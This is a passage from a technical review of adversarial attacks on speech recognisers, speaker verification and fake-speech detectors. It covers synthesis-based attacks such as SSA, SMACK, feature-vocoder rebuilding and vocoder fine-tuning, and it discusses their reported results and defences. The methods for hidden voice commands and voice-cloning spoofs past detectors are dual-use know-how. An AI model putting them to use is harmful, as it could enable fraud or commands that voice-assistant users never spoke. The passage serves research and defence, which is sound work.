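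The search probably needs more steps for speech than for digits. Song and colleagues explained their success by treating the classifier's score as roughly linear in the latent vector. Carlini and Wagner found that this reasoning does not apply well to speech. When they moved a recording in the direction of the gradient, the loss fell at first and then levelled off well before the recogniser returned the chosen sentence. A single step could cause a transcription error, but not a specific one. They attribute this to the feature calculation and the recogniser's many recurrent layers, and they allowed their own search up to 5,000 steps. A generator adds more nonlinear layers before the feature calculation.

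### The Speech Synthesising based Attack

*Synthesising Audio Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) claims to be the first to carry out such an attack, which it calls the Speech Synthesising based Attack (SSA). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2024) repeats that claim in its review of earlier work and describes SSA as a white-box attack.

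Qu and colleagues' generator is a *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE). During training, an encoder turns a real recording $x$ with text $y$ into a range of likely latent vectors, and a decoder tries to rebuild the recording from one of them and the text. A standard CVAE is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x,y)}\big[\log p(x \mid z,y)\big] - KL\big(q(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z \mid y)\big),$$

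where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z \mid y)$ is a simpler distribution from which one can draw latent vectors without a recording. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second keeps the encoder's vectors close to the simpler distribution.

After training, the attacker no longer needs the encoder and can produce speech from a text and a draw from $p(z \mid y)$. SSA therefore has no source input, even though its generator learned from recordings. The inverter of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, supplied a latent vector for an existing image. The KL term also gives the attacker a rough guide to where to search, since vectors that are very unlikely under $p(z \mid y)$ may not decode into intelligible speech.

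Qu and colleagues then use *adaptive sign gradient descent* to search the CVAE's hidden space for a vector whose audio the recogniser transcribes as the chosen sentence. Like Poursaeed and colleagues' attack on StyleGAN, sign gradient descent moves every adjustable number up or down by the same amount at each step. This suits a long chain of networks, where gradients can differ greatly in size. If two latent numbers have gradients of 0.001 and 4, an ordinary step moves the second 4,000 times as far as the first, whereas a sign step moves both equally. However, steps of a fixed size tend to jump back and forth across a good solution. The word "adaptive" suggests that the algorithm changes the step size as it goes, though the abstract does not give the rule.

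The SSA experiments used three datasets. Audio MNIST contains spoken digits and is the closest equivalent to Song and colleagues' handwritten digits. Common Voice contains sentences read by volunteers, and LibriSpeech contains passages from audiobooks. In one demonstration, a synthetic voice says "Open the door please" and the recogniser returns "Close the window for me". In another, the voice says "Send a greeting email to Tom" and the recogniser returns an instruction to transfer a million dollars.

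These demonstrations show that the attack can make a recogniser output whole sentences that sound nothing like the spoken ones, but not how often it succeeds. Qu and colleagues report no success rates, listening scores or counts of failed searches in their abstract or demonstrations. They state in the abstract that the audio sounds natural and misleads leading recognisers, but without these figures one cannot compare SSA with Song and colleagues' search or with Carlini and Wagner's 1,000 successes out of 1,000.

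### What do people hear?

SSA has no original recording to supply the true label, so someone has to check that people hear "Open the door please." Visitors to a demonstration who read that sentence beside the play button are poor judges, because people understand unclear speech more easily when they know what to expect. A fair test would ask listeners to type what they hear without showing them either sentence.

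The best-known listening tests in this field were designed to answer other questions. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, gave each of them 20 tasks from one of three experiments, and excluded three people who failed questions with obvious answers. In each experiment, they compared ordinary recordings with Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings and with altered recordings of their own, in which they hid the added sound beneath louder sounds at nearby frequencies.

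| Question | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Qin and colleagues' attack | Ordinary recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (share answering yes) | 66% | 23% | 19% |
| Which of these two clips is the more natural? (share choosing the original) | 82% | 66% | – |
| Are these two clips identical? (share answering yes) | 24% | 76% | 85% |

Most people in the tests noticed something in Carlini and Wagner's clips, even though an added sound at −31 dB seems negligible.

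Only the first question makes sense for synthesised speech, since the other two require an original. The closest substitute for an original is a clip that the same generator makes from the same text without an attack. Hu and colleagues' exemplars play this role for images. Listeners could transcribe both clips, and any extra mistakes on the attacked one would show how much harder the attack had made the words to understand.

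Naturalness ratings need the same control. Jin and colleagues asked 80 people to rate clips from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), and averaged the ratings to get a *mean opinion score*. Ordinary recordings scored 4.35. Recordings that a model had converted to another speaking style, without any attack, scored 3.50. If a synthesised adversarial clip scores 3.5, the generator alone might therefore explain why it scores lower than ordinary recordings. A high score also doesn't show that the words are right, because a clear and pleasant voice that actually says "Close the window for me" would score well but be useless to the attacker.

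### Counting errors in a transcript

The usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the *word error rate*. It adds up the words that the transcript substitutes, deletes and inserts, and divides the total by the number of words in the correct text:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

A targeted attack can be scored by the recogniser's error rate against the spoken text, which measures how badly it transcribed the speech, and by its error rate against the chosen transcript, which measures how close the attacker came to the target. For the demonstration sentences, some possible answers would score as follows.

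| Recogniser's answer | WER against the spoken text | WER against the chosen transcript | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the door please | 0% | 80% | No |
| open the window please | 25% | 60% | No |
| close the window for him | 100% | 20% | No |
| close the window for me | 100% | 0% | Yes |

The attack in the first row fails completely, but its error rate against the chosen transcript is 80% rather than 100% because both sentences contain "the". An average of these rates could therefore look like partial success even if no attack had worked. Insertions can also push the rate above 100%.

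Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if the transcription matches the target phrase exactly. This rule is strict, since a voice assistant might well carry out a command with a small spelling mistake. But it is a good rule for judging an attack because it is hard to satisfy by accident.

Counting any wrong transcript as a successful attack would greatly overstate the attack's success. On 1,000 ordinary LibriSpeech recordings, Lingvo had a word error rate of only 4.47%, but it made at least one mistake in 41.4% of the sentences, compared with an error rate of 1.6% for the digit classifier discussed earlier. An untargeted attack on speech therefore needs an unattacked control even more than an attack on digits does.

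### Through a loudspeaker and a room

If an attacker can send a file directly to the recogniser, the audio has to work only in digital form. To fool a voice assistant in someone's kitchen, it must also survive a loudspeaker, the room's echoes and a microphone. Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings failed when played aloud, a problem the two researchers did not solve. They could make the recordings withstand added noise by letting the perturbation grow by about 10 dB, and MP3 compression by letting it grow by about 15 dB.

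Researchers describe a room by its *impulse response* $r$, which records the echoes that follow a single click. The microphone then receives the convolution of $r$ with the sound:

$$(r * x)_n = \sum_k r_k\,x_{n-k}$$

Each sample is a mixture of the present sound and fainter copies of earlier ones. The attacker does not know the room in advance, so Qin and colleagues drew a simulated room at random for each step of the search and minimised the average loss. For synthesised speech, the same idea gives

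$$\min_z\; \mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell(r * g(z,y),\,t)\big].$$

The attacks were tested on 100 recordings in 100 simulated rooms that had not been used in the search. Carlini and Wagner's attack never succeeded there. The robust version produced the exact target sentence in 63% to 65% of cases, depending on how loud the perturbation was allowed to be. In the same rooms, Lingvo transcribed only 31.4% of unaltered sentences entirely correctly, about half the robust attack's success rate.

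Making the perturbation robust also made it audible. Every listener heard noise in the robust clips, while 6% heard it in ordinary ones. When Qin and colleagues hid the added sound under louder frequencies, 83% still heard noise and the success rate fell to about 50%. This refinement failed completely for roughly a fifth of the clips.

Qin and colleagues used simulated rooms, and they say that their examples did not fully work when played through the air. In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter (2019) played their examples through a loudspeaker in several environments. Like Qin and colleagues, they began with a recording, and they report that the attack worked and that listeners could hardly notice it.

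Synthesis might make this trade-off easier. A perturbation must be quiet because it does not belong in the recording, but a generator can audibly change the pitch or pace of a voice without adding noise. Such changes may survive an echo better than faint sounds do, though this is only a conjecture. A search through a speech generator could still produce examples that depend on fragile detail, as AdvDiff seems to do with images, unless the loss includes the effects of simulated room acoustics.

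### Do other recognisers make the same mistake?

Carlini and Wagner left open whether their examples would fool several recognisers. For targeted attacks, the answer has mostly been no. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the reasons by changing one stage of the recognition process at a time. They identified six factors that affect targeted transfer:

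- the type of input
- the calculation of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), the compact description of each frame that many recognisers use
- the recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next
- the type of output
- the size of the vocabulary
- the length of the sequence

The transcript's length matters because all of its characters must carry over to a second recogniser, whereas an image attack needs only one label to carry over. If each character had a 95% chance of carrying over, independently of the others, all 23 characters of "Close the window for me" would carry over only 31% of the time. At 90% per character, the rate would be 9%. Real characters are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

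Abdullah and colleagues studied attacks that optimise the audio against a known recogniser. SSA also works this way, and most of the six factors are properties of the recogniser rather than of the sound. Synthesised examples will therefore probably transfer poorly too, although the experiments by Abdullah and colleagues do not establish this.

Results vary more among newer recognisers. Some, such as those built on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts. Adding noise 30 dB below the speech has made these recognisers return sentences the attacker chose, with up to 80% accuracy. Experiments that isolated the cause found that pretraining on speech without transcripts was the main one.

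Whisper is a better test because it is a recent and widely used recogniser. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR* (2024) describes transfer attacks on Whisper and similar models as unexplored. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) altered 200 LibriSpeech recordings to make adversarial examples against DeepSpeech2. They used existing attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's and a faster one called FAAG, and tested the examples on Whisper-large-v3 and on the commercial recognisers of Alibaba and iFlytek.

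They also added a loss of their own. It takes a real recording $x_t$ of someone saying the chosen sentence and passes both this recording and the altered one through the lower layers $E$ of a speech model. It then rewards the altered recording for producing similar activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AR} = 1 - \cos\big(E(x'+\delta),\,E(x_t)\big)$$

The lower layers respond to basic features of the sound, which different recognisers are more likely to share. The next table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The quality score comes from an automatic system that predicts listeners' ratings from 1 to 5.

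| Attack | Speech-to-noise ratio | Quality | Alibaba | iFlytek | Whisper-large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 8.8 dB | 1.71 | 12.5% | 26.0% | 29.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner, with the new loss | 8.8 dB | 1.72 | 38.5% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| FAAG | 15.0 dB | 2.71 | 5.0% | 20.5% | 10.5% |
| FAAG, with the new loss | 13.1 dB | 1.92 | 27.5% | 41.0% | 42.0% |

Jin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if more than half of the characters in the transcript differed from the original text, whatever the recogniser returned instead. The percentages therefore don't measure targeted success, and most of these errors would not help an attacker who wants a specific command transcribed, such as one to close the window.

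The clips were also very noisy. At 8.8 dB, the added sound carries about 13% as much power as the speech, and the clips' quality score was poor, at 1.7 out of 5. Any recogniser might make some of the same errors with that much noise, and the comparison doesn't include equally loud random noise. However, the new loss does seem to have an effect beyond adding noise, because it doubled the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack on Whisper without making the added sound any louder.

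It could also change what people hear, because it pulls the clip towards a voice saying the chosen sentence. Jin and colleagues did not ask listeners to transcribe the clips. This would be a serious gap in an attack on synthesised speech, because the same pull would tend to make the spoken text harder to understand.

*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) takes a similar approach. Its search starts with a recording of the command at reduced volume, then optimises the added sound against several different recognisers, so it does not need to query the target. According to the paper, people may still notice the examples when a loudspeaker plays them.

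All of these transfer tests altered existing recordings. Jin and colleagues mention SSA only as an attack that requires white-box access. That requirement is less restrictive than when the leading recognisers were private, because anyone can now download Whisper's weights. An attacker could run the search against a service that uses an unmodified copy, without relying on transfer.

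## Which other speech attacks use synthesis, and what do they start from?

Qu and colleagues' attack starts from a text and a random latent vector. Several other attacks on speech systems also synthesise their audio, but many start from a recording, which provides the true label as long as the attack doesn't change the words.

Four of these attacks target transcription. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) changes the melody and pace of a recorded sentence. Jin and colleagues (2024) give recordings a different speaking style. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) alters a numerical description of a recording and rebuilds the sound from it. *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) needs no recording, but it is meant to produce speech that people cannot understand.

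The other three target systems that analyze the voice instead of the words. *Speaker verification* checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person, and a *fake-speech detector* checks whether a person or a machine produced it. *DoubleDeceiver* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) attacks both at once with imitations of a person's voice. *Description of a Multi-Stage Audio Spoofing System in ADD Challenge 2023* (Hua, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar system, entered in a competition for fooling detectors. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Cui, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) retrains part of a speech generator instead of altering its output.

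| Attack | Starts from | What the attacker adjusts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | A recording and its text | Melody and pace | Speech and speaker recognisers |
| Jin and colleagues | A recording, plus another one for the style | Style code, or added noise | Speech recogniser |
| Liao and colleagues | A recording | Features from which a vocoder rebuilds the sound | Speech recognisers |
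| Qu and colleagues | A text | Latent vector | Speech recogniser |
| Cheng and colleagues | A text | Features inside a speech synthesiser | Speech recognisers |
| Cui and colleagues | A text | The vocoder's weights | Fake-speech detectors |
| Zhang and colleagues | A text and a sample of a person's voice | Added noise | Speaker verification behind a detector |
| Hua and colleagues | A text and recordings of a person | Voice, added noise and pauses | Fake-speech detectors |

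### Changing how a sentence is spoken

*Prosody* is the melody and rhythm of speech, including its pitch, its loudness and the length of each syllable. The generator that Yu and colleagues adapted takes a recording $x_0$, its text $t_0$ and a list of numbers $p$ that controls the prosody from moment to moment:

$$x^* = G(t_0, x_0, p)$$

In SMACK, the text determines the words, the recording supplies the speaker's tone of voice, and the attack changes only $p$. Because the generator produces a new waveform, $x^*$ can differ from $x_0$ at every sample. SMACK is therefore closer to synthesis from text than the other attacks that need a recording are.

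The attacker sees only the recogniser's transcript and cannot compute a gradient. A genetic algorithm first mutates and recombines candidate lists, and also lengthens or shortens them. The attack then refines the best list by trying $K$ random changes $u_k$ and weighting each by the loss $L$ that it produces:

$$\nabla_p L \approx \frac{1}{\sigma K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(G(t_0,x_0,p+\sigma u_k),\,t\big)\,u_k$$

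Here $t$ is the chosen transcript and $\sigma$ sets the size of the trial changes. Changes that raise the loss get more weight, so the sum points roughly in the direction that increases the loss, and the search can move in the opposite direction.

A transcript changes in discrete steps, so the search needs a loss that measures partial progress. Changing "book" to either "back" or "ok" takes two edits, but "back" sounds more like "book". Yu and colleagues therefore combine the number of edits with a measure of sound similarity, and add an automatic rating of speech quality.

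The experiment covered 500 recordings, five target phrases for each, and five recognisers. On average, the attack produced the exact target phrase 84.9% of the time. But each target phrase replaced some or all of the original words with others of the same part of speech, and the attack worked better when the original and target sounded alike. The average would probably be lower for pairs as different as "Open the door please" and "Close the window for me".

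Yu and colleagues also asked 168 people to type what they heard, a check that a from-scratch attack on speech needs. Their word error rate was 4.68% for the adversarial clips, 2.15% for the original recordings and 18.8% for clips from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The test used only four clips of each kind, so a single unclear sentence could have shifted these figures noticeably. It also included no non-adversarial clips from the same generator.

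The results over a loudspeaker support the conjecture that audible changes to a voice survive being played across a room better than faint noise does. At half a metre, SMACK succeeded 56.8% of the time, compared with 23.6% and 33.7% for two perturbation attacks. At two metres, SMACK's rate fell to 30.4%, and theirs fell to 4.7% and 12.8%.

Jin and colleagues use a model that separates a recording into content, pitch, rhythm and timbre. They keep the content and timbre of the source recording and take the pitch and rhythm from another one. In the simpler version of their attack, they convert the recording to the new style and then add an ordinary perturbation. In the other version they add no noise, and instead adjust the style code $s$, which describes pitch and rhythm:

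$$\min_s\; \ell\big(D(E_c(x),\,s),\,t\big)$$

$E_c$ extracts the content from the source recording $x$, $D$ turns content and style back into sound, and $\ell$ is the CTC loss for the chosen transcript $t$. The search starts from the style code of the other recording.

With 100 recordings and full access to DeepSpeech2, the noisy version succeeded 85% of the time and the style-code version 82%. Listeners rated the style-code version much higher, at 3.68 out of 5 against 2.10. The style-code score was slightly above the score for converted speech without an attack, but the difference may be due to chance, since listeners rated only four unattacked clips.

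Jin and colleagues' attack succeeded 76% of the time when they adjusted only the rhythm code and 8% when they adjusted only the pitch code. Replacing the rhythm code with random numbers made the words unintelligible. The code that matters most to the attack therefore also affects what people hear, so keeping the content code fixed does not guarantee that the true label stays the same. The listeners rated quality and compared styles but did not transcribe the clips.

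### Rebuilding a recording from altered features

Liao and colleagues pass a clean recording $x$ through an encoder $E$, add a change $\delta$ to the resulting features, and turn them back into sound with a vocoder $V$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V(E(x)+\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_F \le \rho\,\|E(x)\|_F$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. With $\rho = 0.1$, the change can be at most a tenth as large as the features. The encoder is WavLM-Large, which learned from speech without transcripts, and the vocoder is HiFi-GAN. The attack doesn't change the weights of either. The encoder plays the same role as Zhao and colleagues' inverter for images, so this attack also falls between perturbing an input and generating one from scratch.

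WavLM-Large describes each fiftieth of a second with 1,024 numbers, so the search space for a two-second recording has 102,400 adjustable values, compared with 32,000 samples in the waveform. The vocoder, not the size of this space, limits the attack, because it tends to turn whatever features it receives into something like speech.

The attack is untargeted. It runs for 50 steps, about ten seconds, and lowers the probability that OpenAI's Whisper-small assigns to the correct transcript. Penalties discourage unusual energy above 6,000 Hz and features that jump from frame to frame. Liao and colleagues then tested the finished clips on versions of Whisper-small with various defences, none of which the search had used. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech.

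| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 6.45% | 6.76% | 6.17% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 16.28% | 15.47% | 8.38% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84% | 30.29% | 42.04% | 55.36% | 42.38% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52% | 6.11% | 7.52% | 7.62% | 6.80% |
| Feature-vocoder | 75.43% | 71.26% | 68.39% | 57.03% | 70.86% |

VMI-FGSM is a perturbation attack designed to transfer between models, and Muting Whisper puts a short fixed sound before the speech to make Whisper return nothing. Both work better than the feature-vocoder attack when there is no defence. Adversarial training nearly eliminates the effect of PGD and Muting Whisper but barely affects the feature-vocoder attack, which still causes an error rate of 71.26%, compared with 8.69% for PGD. The gap is smaller for VMI-FGSM, which causes an error rate of 30.29%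 under adversarial training and is within two points of the feature-vocoder attack under WaveGuard.

Rebuilding speech with a vocoder can itself cause recognition errors. In the closest control, Liao and colleagues removed the term that misleads the recogniser, and the word error rate was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% for the clean recordings. The vocoder therefore seems to account for about 2 of the 71 percentage points that the attack adds on the undefended model. This run still included the penalties, so it was not a plain reconstruction. Liao and colleagues do not report the same control for the adversarially trained models, which might handle rebuilt speech less well, but this alone is unlikely to make them get most of the words wrong.

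Ten volunteers transcribed the clips with a word error rate of 5.47%, so people could still understand them and most of the recogniser's errors were real mistakes. Their transcripts are much better evidence than a quality score, although the group was small and the paper doesn't give their error rate on clean recordings.

The clips also misled other recognisers. Whisper-large had a word error rate of 52.96%, and recognisers built on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 had rates of about 40% and 42%. Any wrong word counts as an error here, so these results are consistent with the poor transfer of targeted attacks on speech.

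In the Chinese experiments, Whisper-small with the AudioPure defence had a character error rate of 27.67% on clean recordings but only 5.96% on recordings with the Muting Whisper sound. These results look unreliable because an attack should not make speech so much easier to transcribe. The clean figure may be wrong.

A version without a source input would replace $E(x)$ with features that a speech synthesiser predicts from text. Liao and colleagues did not try this, and their results do not show how well it would work.

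### Speech that people should not understand

Like Qu and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues start from a text, but with the opposite aim. Their text is the command that the recogniser should return, and they try to make the spoken version incomprehensible to people.

They use Tacotron 2, whose encoder turns the text into a list of numbers $e$ and whose decoder turns those numbers into a spectrogram $M(e)$. The attack looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the spectrogram as different as possible:

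$$\max_\delta\; \|B(M(e+\delta)) - M(e)\|^2 \quad \text{while the recogniser still returns the command}$$

The blurring step $B$ weakens low frequencies and can add noise. Another term keeps the speech about the same length, and a vocoder then produces the sound. The attacker computes all gradients in the synthesiser and queries the recogniser only to check its output. The speech already contains the command at the start, so the search does not have to find it and needs few queries. A successful clip took about 35 queries on average, compared with more than a thousand for SMACK.

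With the best settings, 46 of 48 attempts succeeded across 12 phrases and four commercial recognisers. People should hear no words in a successful clip, so it is supposed to have no true label. That makes it resemble a fooling image or a hidden voice command rather than a from-scratch adversarial example.

If people understand the command, the recogniser's answer is correct. Twenty volunteers transcribed 32 clips with an average word error rate of 80%, but the rate was 55% for the five native English speakers. Several reviewers of the paper found the samples "easily intelligible". Some of the clips may therefore be distorted commands that people can understand and recognisers transcribe correctly.

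This would also help explain why between 74% and 100% of the clips, depending on the recogniser, still worked three months after Cheng and colleagues made them. In a separate test, they found signs that recognisers that cope well with noise are easier to attack this way, even though better recognition of distorted speech would help against most adversarial examples.

### When the attacker already knows the right answer

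In speech recognition, someone has to listen to a clip to establish which words it contains. In speaker verification and fake-speech detection, the attacker already knows the correct label. A verifier is wrong if it accepts a clip as Alice when she did not speak, and a detector is wrong if it labels a program's output real. Changing the sound does not change who or what produced it, so the labels need little checking.

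However, these answers concern where a clip came from, not how it sounds. A good imitation might fool Alice's friends as well as the verification system. As with DeepDGA's domain names, the system's mistake would then not conflict with human perception, so the clip would not be a from-scratch adversarial example in the sense used for images.

SMACK's attack on speaker recognition comes closer to the stricter meaning. Yu and colleagues changed the prosody of one person's speech until a system identified it as another person's, without a sample of that other person's voice. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time on average. Listeners then compared the clips with real speech from the person the system had identified. They wrongly judged the speakers to be the same, or were unsure, in 7.82% of cases, compared with 4.6% for ordinary pairs of different speakers.

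Zhang and colleagues do the reverse and imitate the target speaker. Their synthesiser needs a text and a short sample of the person's voice. They then add a perturbation to the synthetic clip to mislead a fake-speech detector and a speaker-verification model together:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\Big(x_i - \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla J_{\text{fake}}(x_i) + \nabla J_{\text{speaker}}(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

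Each loss $J$ falls as the corresponding model gets closer to accepting the audio, $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping keeps every sample within $\epsilon$ of the synthetic original. This is an ordinary perturbation attack on a newly generated input.

The experiments used 4,000 synthetic clips imitating 40 speakers. Without a perturbation, 59% of the clips passed speaker verification on average, but only 0.1% passed the detector. At the smallest perturbation limit, an average of 69% passed both, even though the attack had computed its gradients on other models. At the largest limit, 98.3% passed both with the best combination of models.

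These perturbations transferred well, perhaps because the attacker needs only two yes-or-no decisions rather than a whole transcript. The synthetic voice also helps, since more than half of the clips passed verification before they were perturbed. At the largest perturbation limit, the added sound had about 4% of the speech's power, so people might well notice it, but Zhang and colleagues report no listening test.

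Hua and colleagues found that a perturbation contributed much less. They synthesised speech from text, converted it to the target speaker's voice and, in some tests, added a perturbation. They measured the effect with the *equal error rate*, the detector's error rate at the threshold where it accepts synthetic speech as often as it rejects real speech. A detector that guesses at random has an equal error rate of 50%.

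The average over three detectors was 35.8% without the perturbation and 37.0% with it. These detectors already did poorly on the unaltered speech, while Zhang and colleagues' synthetic clips almost never got past the detectors in their study. Adjusting the silences to resemble those in real recordings raised the average more, from 35.8% to 52.0%. Some detectors therefore seem to rely partly on the pauses, which most listeners would ignore.

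### Retraining a vocoder against a detector

Cui and colleagues build the attack into the generator, as AT-GAN does for images. Their speech generator has an acoustic model $A$, which turns a text $t$ into a spectrogram, and a vocoder $V$. They leave the acoustic model unchanged and fine-tune the vocoder with the loss

$$L = L_V + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[-\log\big(1-D(V(A(t)))\big)\big],$$

where $L_V$ is the vocoder's ordinary training loss and $D$ is the probability the detector assigns to "synthetic". The second term falls as the detector becomes more confident that the speech is real. The detector's weights stay fixed, and $\lambda$ is 0.05.

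As with AT-GAN, the attack needs extra computation only during training. But AT-GAN keeps its images near those of the original generator, while Cui and colleagues rely on the vocoder's ordinary loss to preserve the speech, much as Dunn and colleagues kept the ordinary GAN loss. The method of Cui and colleagues also draws no latent vector, and it has no intended label to preserve because the right answer is always "synthetic".

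The table shows the equal error rates of three detectors. Cui and colleagues never used AASIST to train a vocoder.

| Vocoder | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.85% |
| Fine-tuned against RawNet2 | 39.05% | 38.33% | 21.09% |
| Fine-tuned against RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.87% | 43.31% | 23.26% |

Fine-tuning against RawNet2 alone misled TSSD almost as much. All three detectors were trained on the same real recordings and on synthetic speech from the original vocoder, so they may have learned to recognise traces of that vocoder, which any further training could change. This could partly explain why the attack appears to transfer much better than AT-GAN. The paper does not test a vocoder with the same amount of extra training but without the detector term, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the attack.

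The results on quality also lack this control. Twenty expert listeners found speech from the fine-tuned vocoders more realistic than speech from the original, and an automatic measure of the distance from real speech fell from 31.25 to 22.95 and then to 17.81. Extra training alone might have produced part of this improvement.

The detectors may still have helped. In Dunn and colleagues' work on images, making the pictures more misleading tended to make them less realistic, because the target model classified what they showed. A fake-speech detector classifies speech as real or fake, much as the discriminator in a GAN does, so changes that fool it can also improve the speech. People would still have to check the words. Gibberish from a vocoder is correctly labelled "synthetic", but it would be useless to someone who wants to convey a message.

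### What the defences assume

In Liao and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training prepares a recogniser for small changes to the waveform. Speech rebuilt by a vocoder may not be close to the original waveform, because a vocoder can shift the phase of the sound wave, which changes many samples but is hardly audible. AudioPure purifies the sound with a diffusion model, as DiffPure does with images, but it has to preserve the speech, and the feature-vocoder attack changes the speech itself.

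None of these defences had been trained on examples from the new attack, so the results show only that robustness to added noise does not carry over to it. A defender could add the attack's clips to the training data. Generating 10,000 clips, at ten seconds of computing time each, would take one graphics card about 28 hours, though the defender would need new clips as the recogniser changed. Cheng and colleagues suggest a similar defence against their own attack, training on altered features, but could not test it because they had no access to the commercial models.

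Another defence transcribes part of a recording and checks whether the result agrees with the transcript of the full recording. It works because a perturbation's effect depends on the whole clip. Yu and colleagues tested this defence on 100 clips from SMACK and 100 from a perturbation attack. The probability that the detector ranked a random adversarial clip as more suspicious than a random ordinary one was 0.92 for the perturbation attack and 0.534 for SMACK, where guessing gives 0.5. Changes in prosody apparently leave the transcript of part of a clip consistent with the transcript of the whole.

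Simple filters did better against Cheng and colleagues' clips. Reducing the sampling rate to 12,000 samples a second left 17 of 44 successful clips working, and removing frequencies below 500 Hz left only 6. These tests assume that the attacker did not expect the filter. An attacker who did could apply it during the search and keep only the clips that still work.

A speech recogniser could also reject any audio that a fake-speech detector classifies as synthetic. When Yu and colleagues ran a detector on 120 clips from their speaker-recognition attack, it classified 94.2% as genuine. They did not test non-adversarial speech from the same generator, so the detector may have been poor at recognising that generator's output in general. A stricter detector would also block people who use a speech synthesiser to talk.

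Jin and colleagues propose converting every recording to one standard style before transcription, which would remove anything an attacker had hidden in the pitch or rhythm. They did not test this. It assumes a model can separate style from content, and their experiment with the rhythm code suggests the separation is incomplete.

The obvious defence is to retrain fake-speech detectors on speech from the altered vocoder, which Cui and colleagues did not try. The attacker could then fine-tune the vocoder against the new detector, just as Dunn and colleagues successfully kept retraining their image generator. Speech might turn out differently, because each round would also push the vocoder towards more realistic sound, leaving fewer differences from real speech for a detector to find.
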